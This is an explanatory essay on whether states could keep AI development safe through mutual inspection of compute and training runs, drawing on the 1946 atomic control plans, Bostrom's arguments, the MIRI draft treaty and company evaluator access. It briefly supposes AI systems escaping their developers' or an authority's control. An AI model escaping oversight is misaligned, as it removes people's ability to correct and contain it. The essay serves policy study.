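# Mutual verification between states as an alternative to a single global authority over AI

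## The question and the background it needs

In mutual verification, independent parties, usually states, inspect one another to check that each keeps an agreed rule. They may do this directly or through a shared body, but no higher authority can force them to comply. The United States and the Soviet Union used such arrangements to limit their nuclear weapons, and some researchers now propose one for artificial intelligence (AI). These researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because its developers lose control of it. They also either doubt that governments will hand the problem to a single global body or think that governments should not.

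### Two rivals and a declared training run

Suppose two rival states agree to tell each other before starting any training run above a set size. A training run is the long computation that builds an AI model. The agreement requires only notice, but each state would still want a good deal of assurance before relying on it.

Each state would need to check what the other's known data centres are computing and whether the other has data centres it hasn't disclosed. The first task requires access and instruments, while the second requires searching a whole country, along with any computers the other state rents abroad.

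Each state would also need to learn of a violation before the training run ended, because a finished model is a computer file that its owner can copy to another site within hours. Destroying the data centre after that would not destroy the copy.

A state that catches another cheating must then decide how to respond. It could demand an explanation, send inspectors, cut off trade, start an undeclared training run of its own or, at the extreme, attack the facility. Catching the cheating state achieves little if it can withstand all of these responses.

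### Chips, data centres and training

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, computers feed the model huge amounts of text, images and other data, and adjust the weights a little at a time so that its outputs improve. Later stages of training give the model tasks and reward success. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights without changing them. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a company with millions of users, or a state running thousands of copies at once, can use as much computation to run models as to train them.

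Both jobs need specialised chips that do many simple multiplications in parallel. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, began selling one called the H100 in 2022, and analysts still count computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", so a newer chip that is three times as fast counts as three. Developers install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. This computing power is called "compute".

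Most proposals for verification monitor compute because chips are easier to track than the data and algorithms that also go into a model. People can easily copy data and algorithms and carry them across a border unnoticed. Inspectors can count chips, which draw electricity and give off heat, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, so the size of a training run is a usable but rough indicator of what the model will be able to do.

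Trade between the United States and China already shows the limits of that approach. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, as China tries to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. But as it catches up, Nvidia's sales records will account for a shrinking share of the compute in China, and anyone counting chips there will need access to Chinese factories. A state's compute can also be outside its own territory. Chinese firms can rent computing power in overseas data centres, and the US Commerce Department had just tightened its restrictions on chips in those centres.

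Some arithmetic gives the example a scale. Put the line at 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses to pick out the largest models. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-managed run gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The length of the run is then

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second).

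Allowing 1.4 kilowatts per chip for the chip itself, its share of the server and the cooling, the results come out roughly as follows.

| H100-equivalents in the run | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years |

A cheat must therefore trade speed against concealment. A site with 100,000 chips finishes training in a month, but it uses as much power as a small city and is hard to conceal. A site with 1,000 chips could be hidden inside an ordinary office block or factory, but the model would be obsolete before training finished. Between these extremes, whether a regime can reliably find a 10,000-chip site depends on its detection floor, the smallest hidden facility or training run that it can count on catching.

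### Declare, check, respond

Any verification regime has to go through the same sequence of steps, starting with declarations. In the example, each state would list its large data centres, say how many chips each one holds, and give notice of any run above the line. Declarations are useful even though a state can lie in them, because they make any large site missing from the list a violation in itself. A rival who finds such a site does not have to prove what the machines inside were doing.

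States have two broad ways to check compliance. One is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, used from a distance without the other side's help or permission. A satellite can pick out a new building of the right shape, a new substation or a bank of cooling units, and an infrared sensor can detect whether the site is giving off a lot of heat. Neither can show whether a data centre is being used for a forbidden training run, a permitted one or a video site.

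On-site inspection can go further. Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers, examine power and network records and, with the right equipment, test whether the machines did the computation their owner reported (workload verification). But the same access may reveal model designs, military work or security weaknesses to a rival. Arms-control specialists call this the transparency–security trade-off, and it is the main reason a state that intends to comply might still refuse inspectors.

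If checks in a mutual regime find a violation, the response has to come from the other parties. A shared inspection body can report the violation but cannot punish it unless its members act.

Two further terms tie the sequence together. Breakout is a party's dash, secret or open, from compliance to the forbidden capability. Timely warning is detection early enough for the others to respond before the breakout succeeds. As a condition, it reads

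time to detect + time to respond < time to break out.

If analysts need three months to notice a suspicious site and become confident of what it is, and their government needs another three to choose a response and carry it out, the whole process takes about 180 days. A hidden run on 10,000 chips takes 290 days, so the warning is timely, with more than three months to spare. A run on 100,000 chips would finish five months before the response was complete.

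The fast route to breakout is through a large data centre that already exists and that its owner has declared, so huge hidden sites are not the main danger. Switching a declared site to an undeclared run requires no building work and changes little that is visible to satellites. A new 140-megawatt facility takes many months to build and equip, and a rival can watch for the construction and chip deliveries long before any run begins. A regime that was excellent at finding secret facilities but took a rival's word for what happened inside the known ones could therefore still fail within a month.

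### What "durable" asks

A treaty that two governments sign and keep for five years would be an achievement, but it would not be enough for durable security. That security has to last through changes of government and technology, for as long as the dangerous capability remains within anyone's reach.

Inspectors cannot prevent governments from changing. New leaders may withdraw from the agreement, underfund the inspection body, or interpret the rule as narrowly as its wording allows. If the other side expects this, it has a reason to prepare for breakout even while both sides comply, and anyone who discovers those preparations will see them as a sign of bad faith.

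A fixed compute line becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, a trend known as rising algorithmic efficiency. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its former level each year. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 27, so a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes about 4 × 10²⁴, and the 1,000-chip site in the table could build it in about 107 days instead of eight years. The two states in the example could both obey their rule fully and find that it no longer covered what they were worried about. They could lower the line, but each reduction would bring smaller and more numerous sites under inspection, many of them doing ordinary commercial or scientific work.

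### Diplomacy as of December 2026

None of the main diplomatic steps of 2026, on the terms reported so far, gives one state a right to inspect another's AI work. The United States and China have gone furthest in their talks. Their leaders agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they established a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, both of which the White House labels "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI in general. Neither provides for inspection. The channel depends on each side choosing to report, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell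 the other. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which also noted that President Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. This agreement doesn't provide for inspection either, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how it would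 work. It would be hard to verify anyway, since the only difference between a weapon that waits for a human decision and one that doesn't may be their software.

At home, Trump and six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the audits cover companies, no foreign government takes part, and the commitment is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalized industry self-regulation.

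### Three positions

Diplomacy has thus given rivals ways to talk but very few ways to check what the other says. Writers disagree about what should come next. Some hold that only a single authority, with final power over every state on this matter, could reliably stop all of them from building catastrophic AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader term "singleton" covers such a body. Others, several of whom have drafted treaties, hold that rival states or rival developers could stay secure by inspecting one another continuously, partly with the help of AI, and by binding themselves in advance to penalties. A third group trusts neither arrangement and would have a state rely on its own technological lead, its intelligence services and its ability to threaten a rival that goes too far.

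## The case for a single authority

The best-known early case for putting a dangerous technology under one international body came from people who had first tried to make inspection work. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to form a policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee turned to a small board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, provided the expertise in physics. The board finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) that March.

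The consultants first considered the scheme most people had in mind at the time, in which nations would promise not to make bombs, keep their own atomic industries and admit international inspectors. After studying it in some detail, they agreed unanimously that it offered no prospect of security. Atomic power requires mines, refineries and reactors, most of which are also needed to make bombs, so an inspector who finds a reactor running normally learns little about its owner's intentions. They still regarded inspection as vital, and ruled it out only as the main safeguard while nations owned the dangerous plants.

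The practical burden of inspection was part of the reason. The consultants cited an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to guard against theft or misuse at one diffusion plant, a factory that separates out the uranium needed for bombs. The inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anybody else would, and they doubted that good physicists would want a job auditing and looking for bad faith. Better instruments could probably replace many of those inspectors today, so this part of the case is the most dated. The rest doesn't depend on how many inspectors are needed.

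### Why the consultants preferred ownership

The main objection in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was that national rivalry would reward evasion. The report used the example of a reactor that makes plutonium, under an agreement that allows its use for power but not for bombs. Every country with such a reactor is partway to a weapon and knows that its rivals are too, so the fear that a rival might be cheating gives it a strong reason to start secret work. According to the report, the ban itself would encourage evasion, presumably because a secret bomb is worth most when nobody else has one. More inspectors would not remove that incentive, but ending national control of the reactors might.

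Ownership would also make violations much easier to recognise. If any nation may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to follow the ore and work out what it is for. If only an international agency may mine it, any other mine breaks the rule, whatever the ore is for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls this a "red light". The same would apply to building a reactor. The report argues that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to tell whether a lawful one is being run unlawfully.

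This argument applies quite well to AI. Under mutual verification, the fast route to breakout is through a declared data centre, which its owner is allowed to run. An international body that owned and ran every large data centre would close that route, because there would be no national operators whose computations needed checking.

A single authority would be much more disruptive now than in 1946, however. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these negotiations written with AI in mind, points out that atomic energy then belonged to governments, was confined to a few sites and had no clear economic value. Private companies build most AI, and businesses around the world already depend on it. An authority on the 1946 model would have to take over the core of a working industry.

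The consultants' remaining argument was that an agency that only policed would soon know too little to recognise a new danger or a new way of evading the rules, since inspectors can't look for a device whose principle they have never heard of. The uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were easy to find because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The consultants warned that this was "not a law of nature", and enrichment equipment did later shrink. They therefore wanted the agency to do its own research, even on atomic explosives, so that it would learn of any such change first.

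An AI authority of this kind would build the most advanced systems in the world, or at least work on them as closely as anyone does, so it would be well placed to recognise a dangerous new training method. It would also hold the most dangerous technology, so everyone else's safety would depend on how well they could control the authority.

### The plan and its fallback

The consultants set out six criteria in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for judging any system of safeguards, including their own:

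1. It must cut the problem of enforcement down to a manageable size.
2. It must give clear and reliable danger signals, early enough for other nations to act, alone or together.
3. It must provide security if it works and, if it fails, leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure compared with any other.
4. It must develop the benefits of atomic energy as well as suppress its dangers.
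5. It must be able to cope with dangers that nobody has yet foreseen.
6. It must be international and keep rivalry over the dangerous work to a minimum.

The second of these is the condition of timely warning. The third gets less attention in discussions of AI, although a state deciding whether to join a regime will certainly ask what happens to it if the regime collapses.

To meet the criteria, the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, do all the mining and refining, and build and run the plants that make bomb material. Nations and companies could do the safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. The consultants did not want a complete monopoly because they thought it would be hard to live under and would cause much of the friction and deceit they expected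 from mass inspection.

The plan depended on a line between dangerous and safe activities, and the consultants admitted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the line would move as the technology changed. It was already in the wrong place, because much of the work they classed as safe relied on "denaturing", or treating uranium or plutonium so that it would still run a reactor but could not readily make a bomb. Experts believed in this at the time, but as Zaidi and Dafoe noted, it is not technically possible. An authority with its own laboratories might have found the mistake early, but it would then have had to take back reactors it had already licensed. The consultants raised the question of how to do that but did not settle it.

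As a fallback, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a country that seized a plant would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and the seizure itself would alert everyone. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants by force, since a UN guard could be little more than a token.

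The Authority therefore had a monopoly of ownership but no army, and the plan relied on the other great powers to act against a determined great power. This made the plan closer to a mutual arrangement than it is usually thought to be.

The fallback would also be weaker for AI. A state that seized an authority's data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about a month for a large training run, not a year or more. If the authority's own models were stored there, the state could copy them. Other host states could seize their data centres in response, which would keep a rough balance but also start the race that the authority was supposed to prevent.

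### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan at the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch made enforcement central to the plan. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for swift and certain penalties for acts such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. He also insisted that no Security Council veto should protect a violator, because time would be short. A country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

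Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. The United States, which had the only bombs, would not disarm before controls were working. The Soviet Union objected, with some cause, to many of the early steps in the American plan. Zaidi and Dafoe described how an early survey of Soviet uranium would have given the United States valuable intelligence while it still held its bombs, and it could then have abandoned the process and lost little.

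The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* attributes the plan's failure to go further to the Soviet Union's veto power in the Security Council.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe judged the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

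Like critics at the time, they also thought that the quarrel over the veto missed the point. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, argued in September 1946 that once a nation broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war, whether or not a veto existed. Without the veto, the Security Council could have condemned the Soviet Union but would have been no better able to coerce it. This is a serious objection to any single authority that has legal power but no force of its own.

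The failure shows that two rivals would not hand over their most important weapon in 1946, but it is weaker evidence on whether the consultants were right about inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warned against reading too much into the outcome of a single case. The alternative did no better. In November 1946 Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, but according to the Wilson Center's account, this doesn't mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

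### Bostrom's general argument

The consultants reasoned from the facts of one technology, whereas Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, made an argument that would apply to any technology with sufficiently dangerous properties. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

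The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely: many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. The second feature matters most in a dispute between states over AI.

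Bostrom's example of where it could lead is the "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower developed weapons that could survive an attack, above all submarine missiles, so neither could gain by striking first. Suppose instead that submarines had been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and that nobody could detect a launch in time. Whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and survived fairly well itself. Even if both governments wanted peace, they might have gone to war because each feared the other was about to attack. Bostrom classes this as a "Type-2a" vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so.

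A race can also push competitors to take a risk that none of them wants. Bostrom imagined that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to find out whether it would. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would. He saw the same problem in a race to build machine superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival.

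Some invented numbers show how that choice works. Say that launching now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe for the leader and would carry a 20% risk for its less careful rival, and that if both wait the risk falls to 1%. Let *q* be the chance that the rival launches while the leader waits. Then

risk if the leader waits = 20% × *q* + 1% × (1 − *q*),

which is greater than 10% once *q* passes about 47%. A leader that cared only about safety would therefore launch an unsafe system if it thought its rival slightly more likely than not to do the same. Good inspection could prevent this by showing the leader that the rival really was waiting.

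But leaders also want to win. If the leader would accept five extra percentage points of risk to come first, it launches once *q* passes about 21%. If it would accept more than nine points, it launches even when it is certain that the rival is waiting. Inspection alone can't help then, and something has to stop the leader or take away what it would gain. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a single authority and supporters of mutual verification is about which of these situations states are in, and nobody has measured that.

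Bostrom expected states to fail to act together without effective global governance. They have often failed at easier problems of collective action, and a black ball might give them stronger reasons than usual to cheat on a treaty or refuse to sign it. Close surveillance within each country would not solve the problem, because here the danger comes from the states themselves. He allowed that better surveillance might make arms-reduction treaties easier to verify, but thought it could just as plausibly worsen conflict between states that had no reliable way to settle disputes.

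Bostrom argued that effective global governance makes the solution trivial, because the governing body can prohibit the dangerous use and inspect as intrusively as necessary. It could also keep its own nuclear arsenal in case a state attempted breakout. This would answer Wallace's objection by giving the authority the force that the 1946 plan lacked. Bostrom did not insist on a world government. He thought a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would suffice, as would strong multilateral institutions and possibly a treaty that reliably enforced itself.

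Bostrom's main historical evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of most of their weapons would have made them safer and saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. This is a fair point against relying on negotiation, but the record is mixed. There was no nuclear war, and Bostrom himself gave treaties and nonproliferation efforts part of the credit for only nine states having nuclear weapons. How much of this was luck is still disputed. He cited one estimate that put the chance of avoiding a war between the superpowers below 50%, and also scholars who think the danger was always very low.

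### The argument from timing

Bostrom thought it unwise to wait until a technology that could destroy civilization is clearly in view before setting up an authority. Governments need time to understand why an arrangement is necessary, negotiate it and build the institutions to carry it out. Holdouts can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant country joins, another may have changed its mind. The time between a danger becoming obvious and the last chance to deal with it could be much shorter. The danger could even become obvious only after that chance has passed, if people keep denying it or if explaining it would spread dangerous knowledge.

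The 2026 talks between the United States and China fit this worry fairly well, since they produced no inspection rights while the technology kept advancing.

Yet the argument from timing also counts against a single authority, which is the slowest arrangement to build. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that nations would take a considerable time to adopt its plan and longer to put it into operation, and that plan covered an industry with only a handful of plants. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, an authority that takes twenty years to establish would arrive too late. A weaker agreement that two or three governments could start next year might be worth more, even to someone who accepts everything else Bostrom says.

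### What a single authority could cost

Bostrom treated the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argued that if it may be true, there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger global governance, meaning a reason that others could outweigh. He thought the strength of this reason was roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He expressly declined to judge whether stronger global governance would be good overall, and he said little about its drawbacks because he thought they were already well known.

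The most serious drawback he named is that a world order under one authority has a "single point of failure". If a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because the government could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way. He added that a world government would be remote from the people it governed, might seem less legitimate to them than their own states, and could become sluggish or drift from the public interest.

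The economist Robin Hanson goes further, arguing that a world government would expose humanity to a kind of collective suicide. When one country adopts a disastrous policy, others usually survive to learn from it, but a world government could make the same mistake everywhere at once. The objection is especially strong for AI because, on the consultants' reasoning, the authority would have to stay at the forefront of the technology. Anyone who captured the authority, or any AI system that escaped its control, would then have no rival of similar strength.

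Supporters of a single authority can answer that it would not need broad powers. The 1946 plan left much of atomic energy to nations, and Bostrom's argument calls only for the ability to settle the few problems that could devastate civilisation. But a body that could compel a great power to give up its most valuable technology could probably compel it to do other things, so its limits would depend on its charter and the people who ran it. If it could not compel a great power, other states would have to deal with a violation themselves, as they would have under the consultants' plan.

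As a practical step, Bostrom recommended starting with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. That leaves room for inspection agreements between rivals. But he warned that partial measures protect against only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

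## The case for mutual verification

Someone can accept Bostrom's view of the danger and still doubt that only a higher authority could deal with it. People who take this position often start from the Cold War, particularly from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Schelling and Halperin argued that the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, both wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen, to limit the damage if one broke out, and to spend less on preparing for it. They could bargain over these shared interests without settling their other quarrels. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that Schelling and Halperin described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. On this view, states buy weapons and accept limits on them for the same reason, to be safer.

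The shared interest in AI would be fairly narrow. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need only agree that neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the development of their successors or help someone cause a biological catastrophe. They could still disagree about privacy, censorship and military uses. Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in how much AI research the AI does by itself, and that both slow or pause specified kinds of development when those signs appear.

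### Monitoring in place of trust

Neither government will hold back unless it is fairly confident that the other is doing the same. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that a state does better by complying.

A little algebra shows what "enough" means. Suppose a state that cheats successfully gains *G*, compared with complying, and a state whose rivals catch it in time loses *L*. If *p* is the chance that they catch it in time, complying is the better choice when

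*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, or *p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

Monitoring has to work more than half the time if the gain and the loss are equal, and more than 90% of the time if the gain is nine times the loss.

This is why supporters think monitoring can substitute for trust, but it also shows when monitoring would fail. If winning the race would bring permanent dominance, *G* is so large that no realistic inspection system could deter a state that wanted to win. Daley similarly argues that Cold War agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, and that a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. A deal is plausible if both sides expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to last. Otherwise the leading state has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. The two governments may also disagree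 about which situation they are in.

### Restraint without a ruler

The political theorist Daniel Deudney supplied a broader theory in *Bounding Power* (2007). Scholars of international relations usually distinguish anarchy, in which nobody rules over the states, from hierarchy, in which somebody does. Deudney argued that people are insecure under both, because anarchy exposes them to one another and hierarchy exposes them to the ruler. He called his alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another so that none can dominate. How much restraint they need depends on how easily they can hurt each other, which changes with technology. Two states that were too far apart to fight may need to accept tight mutual restraints once each has missiles that can reach the other within an hour.

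Deudney's main example was the United States between the Constitution of 1787 and the Civil War. The individual states kept their own governments and militias, while the federal government had a small army and divided powers, so neither level could easily overrun the other. The example is encouraging because the states accepted real limits without becoming provinces of an empire. But the federal government could tax citizens and raise troops, which gave it far more power than any inspection body would have. The arrangement also ended in a war over slavery, an issue the country had put off for decades.

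Deudney's idea is attractive for AI because it avoids a single point of failure. Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *What is a Singleton?* that when one state goes wrong, other states may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people can leave. A mutual regime would preserve those protections, because every member would keep its own experts, chips and intelligence services.

Keeping power divided may also make the limits easier to accept. A government that would never take orders about its most valuable technology might agree to a rule that it helped write, that binds its rival equally and that it can abandon if the rival cheats. This is plausible, especially given the current American administration's hostility to global governance. But the talks of 2026 haven't tested it, since neither government has yet offered the other an inspection.

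### Who inspects, who judges and who punishes

Proposals for mutual verification differ mostly in how much they hand to a shared institution. Three designs cover most of the range.

| Design | Who inspects | Who judges | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bilateral inspection | Each state's own inspectors | Each state, for itself | Each state |
| Jointly run secretariat | The secretariat, starting from records that developers must keep | The two governments, using a definition of serious breach that they settle beforehand | The two governments, with penalties that they settle beforehand |
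| Coalition led by the United States and China | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body | A council on which both must agree | The council, or any member acting alone as a last resort |

Direct inspection has the longest record. Under the main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side checked the other's compliance itself, and one treaty, START I, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. *If you can't trust then verify*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, adapts the idea to data centres. The operator keeps a copy of each input it gives the AI and a general description of its contents. The rival's home office then picks outputs to audit, thousands of times a day. It can choose them by any method, including a coin flip, so the operator can't make a few records presentable and hide the rest.

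A state that inspects for itself doesn't have to trust anyone else's report. But when it accuses the other government of a violation, that government will deny it, and third countries will have no neutral account to go by. The method also suits great powers much better than small states, which could not staff the inspections.

Daley outlines a jointly run secretariat for an agreement similar to the opening example, in which two states give notice of large training runs. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. The secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and would ask for limited access to a site if it found a discrepancy. A violator might face extra inspections or lose access to the other side's market. Daley calls the bargain "reciprocal warning". Because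 both sides may keep building AI, it is weaker than a cap on development but should be easier to agree on.

The weak point is national law. Washington and Beijing would each have to rely on the other to make its own companies keep honest records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, doesn't cover this problem or what happens after an inspector finds a violation. Daley doesn't say who would judge ambiguous evidence either, and no cryptographic protocol can settle that.

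### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed of the three designs is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Daley's agreement would give warning of large training runs, whereas MIRI's would ban them. Its main limits are these:

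- Nobody may conduct a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

These limits are very strict. The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the line in the earlier example, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms will keep getting more out of the same compute. The cluster limit supports the training limit, because a cheat who stayed below it would need years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about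 five years at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, since enough progress there would make small clusters dangerous.

States would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve any run above 10²² operations, in writing and at the site, before it began. A technical body would coordinate the work and pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments, which would also continue their own intelligence gathering. The United States and China could therefore check both each other and the technical body.

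The draft's process for judging violations is less convincing. The governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. It would have to approve any challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under the draft's wording, either country could therefore block an inspection of its own secret data centre or a finding that it had broken the rules. Probably neither would sign without that protection. As a last resort, the draft would let any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to destroying AI hardware. Enforcement between the two leading powers would then depend on threats that each could make without a treaty, although under the treaty each would know much more about what the other was doing.

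The MIRI coalition would be mutual between the United States and China but hierarchical for other countries. States outside the agreement could not buy or run advanced AI chips, and states inside it would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues proposed this because they estimated in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. But a government in Delhi or Brasília could fairly conclude that it was facing a single authority controlled by two countries.

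Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

### A joint paper by American and Chinese researchers

Researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere have proposed a more modest starting point in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Safe AI Forum. The paper draws on lessons from past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together, then examines how to turn general aims into checkable claims. For example, a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to verify, but the right evidence would show whether it is true that a particular group of chips performed no training run above 10²⁶ operations in March.

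The paper discusses three approaches to checking such claims: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Taken at face value, oversight means giving people access to staff, documents and systems. Proof means technical evidence that an outsider can check without seeing the secrets behind it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Infrastructure means building the checks into chips and data centres, for instance with devices that record how an operator uses them.

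Shih and colleagues call these approaches complementary. An employee can report an undeclared chip that cryptographic proofs about declared chips would not reveal. They also consider how the two countries might carry out verification research that both would trust, since neither would install a monitoring device that only the other's engineers understood. Some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and the researchers don't speak for their governments. Still, the two sides have developed a common technical vocabulary with very little effort.

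### Inspectors inside the companies

Developers have gone further than governments with oversight, although the inspectors have so far come from independent organisations rather than rival companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him describing this as the key step towards verifying any commitment to slow down.

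Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received office space, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can, however, require some redactions.

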